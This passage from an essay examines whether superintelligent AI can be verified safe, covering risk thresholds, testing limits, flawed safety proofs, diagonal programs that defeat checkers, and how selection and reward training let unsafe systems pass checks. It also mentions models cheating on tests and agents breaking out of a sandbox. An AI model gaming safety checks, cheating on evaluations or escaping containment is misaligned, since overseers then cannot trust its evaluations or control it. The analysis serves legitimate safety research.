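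The chance of accepting something false, or rejecting something true, is now called inductive risk, a phrase that Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, finds in Carl Hempel's work. Rudner's starting point is very close to what defenders of the stakes reply concede about software, but he drew a different conclusion. He suggested only that people should choose their standards openly, not that they should refuse to accept hypotheses when a mistake would be serious.

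Jeffrey disagreed with Rudner that weighing the stakes is the scientist's job. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and neither accept nor reject them, and that the stakes matter only when somebody decides what to do. A batch of polio vaccine has the same probability of being free of live virus whether it is meant for children or for pet monkeys, but that probability might be high enough for the monkeys and not for the children. Rudner had already answered part of this argument by saying that a scientist who settles on a probability is accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is.

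The stakes reply works on either view, because neither man thought that higher stakes weaken the evidence itself. Suppose someone has checked every position the tic-tac-toe program can face, and the program is then wired to a warhead that explodes if the program ever makes an illegal move. The check is as good as it was before. Whether the program ever makes an illegal move is still decidable, and the check still answers it. But a sensible person would want other people to repeat the check on other machines before going near the warhead.

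In the ordinary sense of "verify", how much checking is enough depends on what the program controls. This is the most defensible version of the first premise. It lets a defender say that a calculator is verified and a superintelligence is not, even if the evidence about each is equally good. But "unverifiable" then describes a shortage of evidence rather than an impossibility, and more work can often reduce the shortage.

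Price sums up the principle as "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people may ignore it. His benchmark is commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

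Price's principle, though, is about when a risk deserves attention, not when it is acceptable. A committee might spend a year studying a one in a million risk and then reasonably decide to take it. For a one-off launch, a limit of one in ten million makes sense only if the loss is about ten million times the gain, and Price doesn't argue for that ratio. His principle does support taking warnings about AI seriously, which requires far less than a proof that AI is uncontrollable.

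### A billion decisions a second

Yampolskiy has another reason for thinking that a small chance of failure is too high. He told Fridman that even with 99.9% confidence from formal proofs, people will still run into a problem if they use a system for a hundred years and it makes a billion decisions a second.

A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so this system would make about $3 \times 10^{18}$ decisions. If each decision had its own independent chance ε of ending in disaster, the total risk would be

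$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^{3 \times 10^{18}}.$$

To keep that under 1%, ε would have to be below about $3 \times 10^{-21}$. If this were the right way to count, the defenders would more or less have won the argument, since nobody could show that any system's ε is that low.

Unlike a die, which can come up six on any throw, a program can fail only if it has a fault. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that programs don't wear out as hardware does, and that their faults are "present at the beginning of and throughout a system's lifetime". A program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. The randomness comes from the inputs, which may or may not trigger a fault. If a faulty program receives K inputs per unit of time and each triggers the fault with a constant probability ε, the chance of failure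 by time t is about $1-e^{-Kt\varepsilon}$, which approaches 1 as t grows.

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a system has a fatal flaw, and that each decision by a flawed system triggers the flaw with a probability of $10^{-15}$. Over $3 \times 10^{18}$ decisions, a flawed system is practically certain to fail and a sound one never does, so the total risk is 0.1%. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of disaster per decision is $10^{-18}$. Treating the decisions as independent at that rate would wrongly give a total risk of about 95%.

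Yampolskiy's argument confuses the chance that a proof is right with the chance that each decision is right. When people call a proof 99.9% reliable, they mean it has a 99.9% chance of being right about all the decisions together. The program that adds two to a counter forever, and opens the safe if the counter reads seven, doesn't become more dangerous the longer it runs. If the 99.9% applied to each decision separately, a system making a billion decisions a second would go wrong a million times a second, and nobody would want to run it.

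He also speaks of software that would need "zero bugs" for a hundred years or more. Large programs run for years with plenty of bugs, most of which do no lasting harm. The relevant number is the number of decisions that could lead to a disaster. It may be far smaller than $3 \times 10^{18}$, though it would be hard to say how much smaller for a system connected to everything.

Risk accumulates when the system keeps changing. If each new version has an independent one in a thousand chance of introducing a fatal flaw, a thousand versions carry a total risk of about 63%. Counting versions fits Yampolskiy's view better than counting decisions, because he worries most about systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves. Großmann (2026) argues similarly in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. He points to repeated use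 on a huge scale, AI systems that copy themselves and so spread a single failure, and competition that may favour systems that drift away from what people wanted. If a flaw is either present or absent, repeated use alone adds little risk, but copying makes one failure worse, and drift amounts to a stream of new versions.

The total risk over time depends on how the risk per year changes. A steady 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century and keeps rising towards certainty. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total never gets above about 2%, however much time passes. If it falls more slowly, to half of 1% in the second year, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the total still approaches certainty, but so slowly that it is only about 5% after a century and 19% after a billion years.

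Hunt and Yampolskiy are right that people should count the risk over every future decade. But to show that disaster is inevitable, they would also have to argue that the yearly risk won't fall quickly. It would fall if people found and repaired faults as they went along, or if decades without trouble meant there was probably no flaw. Defenders reject both possibilities because they expect the system to get more capable every year and to hide its faults, and they expect no recovery from the first serious failure. Those expectations come from their other premises, and the size of the loss doesn't support them.

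### What testing can show

However low the acceptable risk is, somebody has to show that a system meets it, and the obvious way is to run the system and count the failures. Suppose you want to be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a billion hours. If it failed at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours would be $e^{-T/10^9}$. That chance falls to 1% after about 4.6 billion hours, so you would have to run the system without a failure for about 525,000 years.

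In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test life-critical systems. Designers of these systems commonly aimed for a failure probability between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ for a mission of one to ten hours. For a target of $10^{-9}$ over ten hours, a tester would have to wait about 1.14 million years to see a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once cuts this to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate, and a decent test would need three, which takes 342 years. They noted that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

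They also examined the usual ways around the problem, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In an experiment by other researchers, the chance that a program failed on a given input dropped from 98% after the first bug fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would need to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

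Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority answer. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two of them would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people tend to make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. For the same reason, adding more checkers may not make a safety proof reliable.

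Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives only one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input. Such a system would need little more than a year of testing, but they doubted that many real-time systems were like that. Others have been a little more hopeful. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

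Butler and Finelli wrote that this leaves engineers in "a terrible bind", because they have to accept a lower standard of reliability or give up on demonstrating it by experiment. They expected major disasters to become more frequent unless methods of design and verification changed, but they assumed that people would keep putting computers in charge of critical systems. People did, including in passenger aircraft.

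Airlines have at least accumulated a record. If each of Price's 100,000 daily flights lasts two hours, the world's aircraft fly about 73 million hours a year and would reach 4.6 billion hours in about 63 years. That total mixes many kinds of aircraft with different software, and it includes accidents that engineers learned from. Nobody could accumulate such a record for a superintelligence if its first failure left no chance to try again.

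The limit on testing supports the stakes reply less than you might expect. The figure of one failure in a billion hours comes from aviation, and a superintelligence might not have to meet it. If the acceptable risk from a launch is 0.1%, about 4,600 launches without a failure would show with 99% confidence that the risk is no higher than that, and that number of trials is manageable. But each trial would have to be a real launch or a close enough imitation, and nobody knows how to stage a realistic launch without running the risk that the trial is supposed to measure.

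The limit also applies only to statistical testing, in which the tester watches what a program does without looking inside. A proof isn't subject to it because it covers all the inputs at once. The obstacle is a lack of time rather than computability. Butler and Finelli's argument also holds for a program that always halts and whose correctness somebody could in principle check by going through every state.

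### When the proof itself may be wrong

A proof escapes the limits of testing, but it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what that does to very small probabilities. When experts report that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening, they really mean that it has that chance if their argument is sound. Call the chance that the argument is flawed f, the chance of disaster if it is sound s, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed d. The real risk is then

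$$(1-f)\,s + f\,d.$$

Suppose a safety proof puts the chance of disaster at $10^{-12}$, but the proof has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster if it does is 1%. The possibility of a flaw then adds $10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}$ to the risk, which is ten million times the reported figure. Lowering that figure to $10^{-20}$ would make almost no difference, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the proof is wrong.

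One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. They also cite a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Experts make mistakes even when they know lives are at stake. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had left one reaction out of their model.

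Their main example is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might produce a kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had about thirty steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. The analysis did contain an error. It relied partly on the Earth and the Moon having survived, but nobody would be around to notice if they hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom spotted this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year, but until then people had been relying on a faulty argument.

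Similar fears arose over the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano cited probabilities below $10^{-40}$ for a black hole disaster at a conference. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a number like that. Ord and colleagues suggested a different test. They supposed that people would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, then had to be below about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. They could not find plausible values for these two chances that met the limit without much further argument, and they concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final word.

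This supports the stakes reply better than anything else in the literature on risk, because it shows why a proof good enough for ordinary software might not be enough when a failure could kill everyone. For an everyday program, an extra one in 100,000 chance of failure hardly matters. Ord and colleagues similarly argue that a one in a million chance of a billion deaths is worth investigating, while the same chance of a house fire isn't.

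But a second, independent argument reduces the risk from flawed arguments, because both would have to fail. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers. Any black holes the collider produced should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably carry an electric charge that made their effects visible elsewhere in the universe. And if they were stable and neutral, the survival of certain old, dense stars would show that they consume matter too slowly to threaten the Earth. So independent arguments can make the remaining risk small enough to accept, despite the verifier regress.

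How many arguments a superintelligence would need depends mostly on the chance of disaster if the safety proof is wrong. For the collider that chance is low, since physicists had no particular reason to expect a catastrophe. Yampolskiy would put it close to one for a superintelligence. In that case, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw gives a total risk of 0.1%, which is about the most that would be acceptable when the loss is a thousand times the gain. A second, independent check that caught nine flaws in ten would reduce the risk to 0.01%, well below that limit. If Yampolskiy is right that people couldn't state what such a proof should prove, there may be no proof to check, but that is a problem with specifications rather than with certainty.

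Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their method may seem "too powerful", since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Nobody on either side of the superintelligence debate thinks the risks with and without superintelligence are equal, and a defender who uses the method has to say why the risk is greater with it.

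Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high probability, just as it raises an extremely low one. Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as someone who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 99.99% "and many more nines". If there is a one in ten chance that Yampolskiy's argument is flawed, and the risk is 20% in that case, the overall risk is about 92%. No argument about the future of AI is reliable enough to support a probability as close to 100% as his.

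This doesn't help his critics much, because the threshold is so low. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that Yampolskiy is wrong, and that if he is wrong the risk is only 1%. Your overall estimate of the risk should then be about 11%, which is about a hundred times too high to justify building if the loss is a thousand times the gain. You would need to be far more confident to favour building. If you gave him a one in 10,000 chance of being right and put the risk otherwise at one in a million, your estimate would be about 0.01%, and building would be worth it. Turing's and Rice's theorems hold in both cases, so they give you no reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

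## The second premise: a system that searches for gaps in the check

The mistake in the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider was an accident, and it makes sense to estimate how often accidents happen. The second premise of the stakes reply is that a superintelligence would look for such mistakes and exploit them. This is called adversarial optimization, a search by an opponent or by the system itself for the cases in which a safeguard fails.

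This premise bears on the theorems more directly than the size of the loss does, because Turing and Rice proved worst-case results. They showed that every checker fails somewhere, and how much that matters depends on how people or programs come across the failures. Suppose a lock takes a six-digit code, and a factory error has left one extra code that opens it. A passer-by who presses six keys at random has a one in a million chance of hitting the extra code. A burglar who tries a different code every second for ten hours has a 3.6% chance of finding it. A burglar who has found the factory's records needs one attempt.

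### The program that does the opposite

Alfonseca and colleagues defeated a checker with programs that contain a puzzle too hard for it to solve. The proof of the halting theorem instead uses a diagonal program, which contains no puzzle and defeats one particular checker. A diagonal program can defeat a particular safety checker in the same way.

Suppose that Check reads any program and always returns "safe" or "unsafe", where an unsafe program is one that opens the safe. Somebody who has the code of Check can write this:

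```
Contrary():
    verdict = Check(the code of Contrary)
    if verdict is "safe":
        open the safe
    otherwise:
        stop
```

Contrary first runs Check on its own code. If Check returns "safe", Contrary opens the safe, and if Check returns "unsafe", it stops without touching the safe. The verdict is wrong either way, because Contrary gets it first and then does the opposite.

A program can obtain its own full code without storing a complete copy, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. It stores a template with a blank in it and fills the blank with the template itself. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any task that needs a program's own text, some program does the task using its own text.

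A third possibility is that Check runs forever without returning anything. Contrary then waits forever and the safe stays shut, so Contrary is a safe program that Check has failed to clear, but Check hasn't returned a false answer.

Franco and Gershenson extend the argument to AI agents. Given any algorithm that labels every agent safe or unsafe, they construct an agent that runs the algorithm on itself, then requests a harmless program if the label is "unsafe" and a dangerous one if it is "safe". The agent always chooses its next step in finite time, as a language model does. The label is wrong for every input the agent could receive.

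A different checker can get Contrary right by running Check and reversing the answer. But somebody can then write a new program that this checker gets wrong. Running both checkers together doesn't help, because the combination is itself a checker and has its own Contrary.

To write Contrary, you need the code of Check or a copy you can run. Contrary also needs enough time and memory to run Check to the end. Pérez-Acle proves a theorem about this memory requirement. Suppose the programs to be judged may use at most m bits of memory. If a checker needed much less than m bits, a program could run the checker, do the opposite and still stay within its limit. So a checker that is always right about these programs must use more than roughly m bits. In the worst case, it must also run for nearly as long as the programs are allowed to.

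A checker with fewer resources than the system it judges must sometimes be wrong or give no answer. Of the mathematical results, this one comes closest to singling out superintelligence, but it is about memory, not intelligence. A video game can come to use more memory than its checker has, just as a superintelligence can. People can give a checker more memory than a program has if they can stop the program from acquiring more.

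Contrary also needs an author who wants Check to fail. The proof assumes that somebody writes the program, so the second premise has to explain why anyone or anything would.

### Programs drawn at random and programs written to deceive

Pérez-Acle measured how much difference a program's author makes. He simulated a simple machine with a few memory cells that hold whole numbers and one instruction that opens the safe. He drew 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% were unsafe.

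His test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if the safe was still shut. With 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4, but it missed 30.2% of those of length 24. At length 24, it missed 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. Across the whole sample, it missed two programs with 64 steps and none with 128 or more. The median unsafe program opened the safe between the second and sixth step, depending on its length, and the slowest took 123 steps.

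In another experiment he wrote a generator that takes the code of any checker and produces a program that defeats it, as Contrary defeats Check. Each program had a budget of between 8 and 1,024 steps, and the checker had to predict whether the safe would open within the budget. He tried eight checkers at eight budgets. The checker that ran the program for the whole budget was right every time, and it was also right about all 40 programs in an ordinary set. The other seven were wrong at every budget. They included one that watched for half the budget, one that searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction, and one that flipped a coin. The coin presumably failed because the simulations used fixed random seeds, so the generated program could reproduce the flip. Pérez-Acle also proves that real coins would not help in general. If a randomized checker were right at least two times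 in three on every program, it could be converted into an ordinary checker that was always right.

The programs that defeated the checkers were only a few hundred characters long, whatever the budget. The checker that watched for half the budget was wrong about them every time, even with a budget of 1,024 steps, although 128 steps were plenty for the random programs. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical", meaning that it seldom affects ordinary programs but is certain to affect one written to defeat the checker.

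He says the simulations don't estimate how deployed AI agents behave or how common adversarial programs are. He drew his random programs uniformly from sequences of instructions, and notes that another distribution would give different rates. The simulations illustrate the constructions but can't prove the theorems. He adds that for any fixed test length, the errors come back as programs get longer, so the 128 steps that were enough here are not a safe number in general.

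The figures may also make the test look slightly better than it is. He labelled a program only when he could establish what it does, for example because it halted or returned to an earlier state, and he left the unresolved programs out of the error counts. A short test would probably be most likely to fail on those programs.

A longer test doesn't remove every error, even on random programs. Pérez-Acle also tested a confidentiality rule that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. A test that compares the two reports after a fixed number of steps wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, and this share did not fall as he lengthened the test from 64 steps to 4,096. Nearly all the programs it refused at 4,096 steps were ones it had also refused at 1,024. They published the same endless report in both runs, but at different speeds, so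 one report was always behind the other. These errors are harmless because the test only refuses programs it could have allowed.

Logicians have asked more generally whether hard cases are rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied Turing machines whose tape has a left end. A machine that moves off that end stops working. Until a random program repeats a state, each move is equally likely to be left or right. A random walk like this, starting at the left end, is certain to step off eventually, and for programs with many states this nearly always happens before any state repeats. You can therefore settle the halting problem for almost every program by running it for as many steps as it has states. The hard cases are confined to a tiny set of programs, which they call a "black hole".

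That result is of limited use to people who check programs because it depends on a detail of the model. The argument fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, and Hamkins and Miasnikov call the situation unsatisfactory. They give the example that if you count every possible text as a C++ program, nearly all of them contain errors that prevent them from running, so almost every program is trivial.

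Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, point out that the choice of programming language greatly affects the share of programs whose halting is easy to decide, although it does not affect whether the halting problem is decidable. They look at languages in which anything a program in another language can output can also be output by a program at most a fixed number of bits longer. In such languages, the share of programs that halt does not converge to a limit as programs get longer.

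Another approach is to wait long enough to know that a program will never halt. For programs of any given length, there is a time by which every one that will halt has done so, so any program still running after that will run forever. But *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* explains that no algorithm can compute that time for every length, so the method is of little use.

A claim about "most programs" therefore depends on how the programs are counted, and it gives neither side much support. Random programs are easy to check, but a critic can't infer that AI will be too, because companies don't build AI systems by drawing instructions at random. For the same reason, a defender can't infer from Contrary that AI will be impossible to check. Whether AI can be checked depends on how the systems that people actually submit to a check were made.

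### What selection does to a check

Suppose developers have a million candidate systems, of which 1% are unsafe. Their check passes every safe candidate and wrongly passes 1% of the unsafe ones. Then 990,000 safe candidates and 100 unsafe ones pass, so the check has cut the share that are unsafe by a factor of about a hundred, from 1% to about 0.01%.

Now suppose the unsafe candidates have already been filtered, leaving only those that pass the check. All 10,000 get through, and 1% of the candidates that pass are unsafe, the same share as with no check. The check still catches 99% of unsafe systems of the old kind, but nobody submits that kind any more.

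Only some unsafe candidates might be selected in this way. If one in a hundred were, 199 unsafe candidates would pass instead of 100, nearly doubling the risk. If one in ten were, 1,090 would pass and the risk would be about 0.11%, which is above the limit of about 0.1% that applies when the loss would be a thousand times the gain. Making the check stricter towards the remaining candidates would then barely help, because nearly all the risk would come from those it cannot catch.

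Selection doesn't require bad intentions. If a candidate fails and the developers throw it away and build another by an unrelated method, they are drawing from the original million, and the figure of 0.01% is right. If they instead adjust the failed candidate until it passes, they may remove the danger, or only the sign of danger that the check detects. If removing the sign is much easier, the risk rises back towards 1%. Real development falls somewhere between the two, since people who build a new candidate remember what worked last time. A check therefore protects developers much more if they use it rarely, at the end, than if they use it at every step to guide their work.

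Repeated attempts weaken a check too. If each attempt by an unsafe system has an independent 1% chance of passing, then 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including a success, and 459 attempts have a 99% chance. However, the first attempt has a 99% chance of failing, and the people running the check would see it fail. They would presumably not let the system try another 458 times. The calculation is worrying only if the system can practise unobserved, or if people treat each failure as a fault to patch rather than a warning.

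### Virus writers and the software people use anyway

If adversaries made software impossible to live with, people would have found out decades ago. Fred Cohen, one of the first computer scientists to study computer viruses, proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that no program can precisely tell a virus from every other program by examining its code. His proof works like Contrary, but the program's final step is to infect other programs. The program calls the detector on itself and infects others only if the detector reports that it is not a virus, so either report is false. In a journal version, *Computer Viruses* (1987), Cohen says he shows the "infeasibility of viral defense in large classes of systems". That is quite close to what defenders of AI impossibility arguments now say about superintelligence.

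Cohen observed that for each virus there is a detection scheme that can catch it, and for each scheme there is a virus that can get around it. He summed this up with a saying from the old West: "ain't a horse that can't be rode, ain't a man that can't be throwed". He did not conclude that people should give up computers, and he thought they might accept a detector that raises false alarms and misses some viruses if it catches a large number of them. He expected the balance between viruses and defences to keep shifting. He also thought it would make sense for users to have a variety of defences, because one ultimate virus might defeat them all if they were identical.

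He also considered whether a virus might arise by chance, and dismissed the worry by comparing it to monkeys at keyboards. Viruses are a problem because people write them on purpose. Pérez-Acle's simulations measure this difference between chance and intent. The theorem proves only that bad cases exist, so it would still be true if nobody wrote viruses.

The computer scientist David Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, proves the same result using the method of Alfonseca and colleagues, with a program that runs another program first and infects a file only if that one finishes. As he describes it, makers of virus scanners balance false alarms, which annoy their customers, against viruses that get through. He also notes that the theorem is about judging programs, not controlling what they do. A computer can run a suspicious program with only a temporary copy of its files, or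 watch it and stop certain actions. Evans sees no theoretical reason why this couldn't work perfectly, but it is hard to say exactly which behaviour is malicious. For example, a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages might be malware, or it might be an ad blocker that the user wanted. Cohen's definition of a virus had a similar problem, since it includes a compiler that compiles a new version of itself.

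Contrary can make any prediction false, but it doesn't work against this kind of control. If a guard between the program and the safe blocks the instruction to open the safe, it stays shut whatever Check returns.

Ordinary software has faced deliberate opponents for about forty years. A theorem of the same kind applies to it, and people have carried on with imperfect protection. A defender can answer that a superintelligence would search for gaps far better than human virus writers do. This may well be true, but the difference is one of degree, and the strength of the answer depends on how much better the search would be and how good the checks are. The defender can also answer that people have survived viruses because they could clean up afterwards, but that reason belongs to the premise about second chances.

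### Whether the system would search

A system has a reason to look for gaps in a check only if it is inclined to do something the check would block, so a safe system has no reason to look. The premise therefore describes what an unsafe superintelligence would do, and a defender who uses it to show that a superintelligence would be unsafe is assuming the conclusion.

The premise does show how little a check may reduce risk. The risk after the check depends on the chance that the system is unsafe and the chance that an unsafe system passes. If a superintelligence could always pass, the risk would be the same after the check as before. In the example above, that would be 1%, ten times the 0.1% limit. If the chance that a system is unsafe were only one in 100,000, the risk would be below the limit even if the check were useless. Yampolskiy thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly be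 unsafe, so for him it hardly matters whether the check works. The premise also matters little to someone who is confident that training produces safe systems. It matters most to people in between, who were relying on the check to reduce a moderate risk.

There is some evidence that present systems exploit gaps. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that models sometimes cheat on a test because they put winning ahead of the explicit or implied rules. It attributes this to a form of selection, in which developers use reward signals to push models towards outputs that seem better, which can teach models to optimize for the wrong things. The capability of present systems is not much in doubt either. Kang and Kim recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had set to work on exploitation tasks broke out of a tested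 sandbox.

Cheating to pass a test differs from deceiving people about whether you are dangerous. A model that cheats at a programming exercise may have no aim beyond a high score, and its cheating may be easy to spot. But a safety check is also a test that developers want their model to pass. If training rewards passing, the process that teaches a model to cheat on exercises could also teach it to cheat on safety checks, even if the model isn't hostile. This version of the premise is much easier to defend than one that assumes a scheming machine, and it already applies to systems far below superintelligence. Developers also have some control over whether it holds, because they decide which checks to train against.

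Companies also search their own systems for weaknesses before release, by paying specialists to attack them and, increasingly, by using AI. A better searcher finds more of the real weaknesses in a given number of attempts, but Kang and Kim's proof about automated testers applies to it too, so a failed search never proves that no weakness exists. They count a system as assured only if a proof is available. A failed search can still be good evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a weakness, and that the attackers would find it nine times in ten if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance of a weakness falls to about 9%.

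The hired attackers miss the remaining 9% of weaknesses, but a superintelligence might find them all, so nobody could rely on it to miss the same ones. How much better it would search depends on its abilities and doesn't follow from the theorems.

### A checker that may refuse

Contrary defeats checkers that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" for every program. A gatekeeper that admits only programs it can prove safe rejects Contrary, and this does no harm because nobody needed to run it.

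Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet its obligations if some checkable list contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list can include or omit any other program. He gives two examples of gatekeepers that already work this way. A verifier in Linux admits small extension programs to the core of the operating system only if it can prove them safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its own safety, and the receiving computer only has to check the proof.

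The same trick of self-reference shows that any set of rules that never certifies an unsafe program must also refuse at least one safe program. Pérez-Acle writes a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules certified this program, it would be unsafe, so they never do. The program therefore searches forever and does no harm. It is longer than the rules by a roughly constant amount. He built such a program for each of four simple sets of rules, adding about 940 characters each time. None of the sets of rules certified its program, and none of the programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

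The share of safe ordinary programs that a check rejects varies a lot. In one of his experiments, cautious methods certified 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions as safe and were never wrong. A crude rule that refuses anything containing the forbidden instruction admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. It never admitted an unsafe machine at any size, and no unsafe machine could have been designed to get past it.

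So it matters whether an adversary can raise a check's chance of failing. If a test misses 10% of the unsafe programs in a particular collection, somebody who searches can choose a program from that 10%. Suppose instead that a proof checker has a one in a thousand chance of containing a flaw that lets a false proof through. An adversary can find the flaw if it exists, but can't make it exist. If two checkers written by different people each have a one in a thousand chance of such a flaw, and the flaws arise independently, the chance that both have one is one in a million, and the adversary would also need a single false proof that gets past both. A second reviewer who catches nine errors in ten gives no comparable protection, because an adversary will submit only the errors that the reviewer misses.

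The flaws found in Lean in 2026 suggest that one in a thousand is too optimistic for a single checker today. Still, people can look for and repair such flaws in a small program that stays the same, but not in every program a superintelligence might submit. Adversarial search is therefore a reason to prefer a small checker that rejects any program it can't clear over a sophisticated one that gives a verdict on every program.

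Nobody has a sound checker for whether a large neural network meets a condition like "will not harm people", because nobody has stated such a condition precisely enough to prove it. Developers check AI with tests and trained classifiers instead. Pérez-Acle remarks that a fast classifier of this sort must err or abstain on some program of about its own size. It also makes errors on many other inputs, and a searching system would find those errors first.

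## The third premise: no chance to correct a failure

If a trained classifier passes a dangerous program, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices and what they can still do about it. Suppose a bank installs new payment software and some customers pay twice. They complain, the bank goes back to last week's version, its programmers fix the bug, and the bank refunds the money. The bank didn't need a proof that the software was correct, because the mistake was quick to find and easy to undo. Many companies plan for such mistakes by giving each new version to one customer in a hundred first, so that a bad version doesn't reach the other 99.

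Being able to try again can make success much more likely. Suppose each version of a program has a 50% chance of being good enough, and a bad version only wastes time. The chance that ten versions in a row are bad is one in 1,024, or about 0.1%. Somebody who could release only one version would have to be 99.9% sure of it to do equally well.

The third premise of the stakes reply is that nobody would get to try again after a failure with a superintelligence. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy said that this separates superintelligence safety from cybersecurity. If somebody hacks your account, you get a new password and a new credit card and move on, but with existential risks "you only get one chance".

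Ordinary software does irreversible harm too. A hospital can't take back leaked medical records, and an airline can't bring back passengers killed by a software fault. But other people survive to find the fault, compensate the families and make the next flight safer. So the premise has to be that after the failure nobody would be left to do these things, or that the survivors would have no power to do them.

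Failures of ordinary software also do little damage largely because people can correct them. A fault that costs $1,000 a day costs $3,000 if somebody fixes it after three days, and $3.65 million if nobody fixes it for ten years. The third premise is therefore partly a claim about the size of the loss, and a defender who has already counted human extinction as the loss shouldn't count its permanence as a separate reason. The premise does add that people wouldn't find out they were wrong while they could still act.

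The third premise doesn't cover every failure of a superintelligence. One that managed a power grid badly might cause blackouts, but if it didn't resist, its owners could switch it off and go back to the old system. The premise requires a system that can stop people from correcting it and tries to, which is close to the adversary of the second premise.

### Irreversible and untested

People who say there will be only one chance often mean both that nobody could undo a failure and that the first real use would have to succeed without a realistic rehearsal. Either can be true without the other. A skydiver whose main and reserve parachutes both fail doesn't get another jump, but people have made millions of jumps with similar equipment, so skydivers know that the risk is small. Nobody has played a new phone game before, but if it crashes, the player can restart it.

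Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats these as separate difficulties in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He illustrates them with spacecraft. NASA's Viking 1 lander, built to accept software updates by radio, had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to weaken. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, even one to repair the damage, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that the ability to correct errors can't remove the underlying danger, because some errors destroy that ability. One reader objected that NASA could have caught this mistake on Earth with more care.

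NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidizer vapour, which built up during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. A test in a vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced those conditions. Yudkowsky adds that NASA knew the relevant physics almost exactly, whereas AI developers understand far less about what happens inside their systems.

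Other engineers have succeeded the first time. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, and says that people generally succeed at such tasks by first working in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to learn from. Two months before Apollo 11, the crew of Apollo 10 flew the landing craft to about 15 kilometres above the Moon and came back. During the Apollo 11 descent, the guidance computer ran short of capacity and raised alarms, but its programmers had designed it to drop less important work when that happened, and the landing went ahead.

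Practice can also mislead. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Some of its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. But the new rocket picked up sideways speed faster, and one number grew too large for the space the programmers had given it. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way. Engineers corrected the fault, and Ariane 5 stayed in service until 2023.

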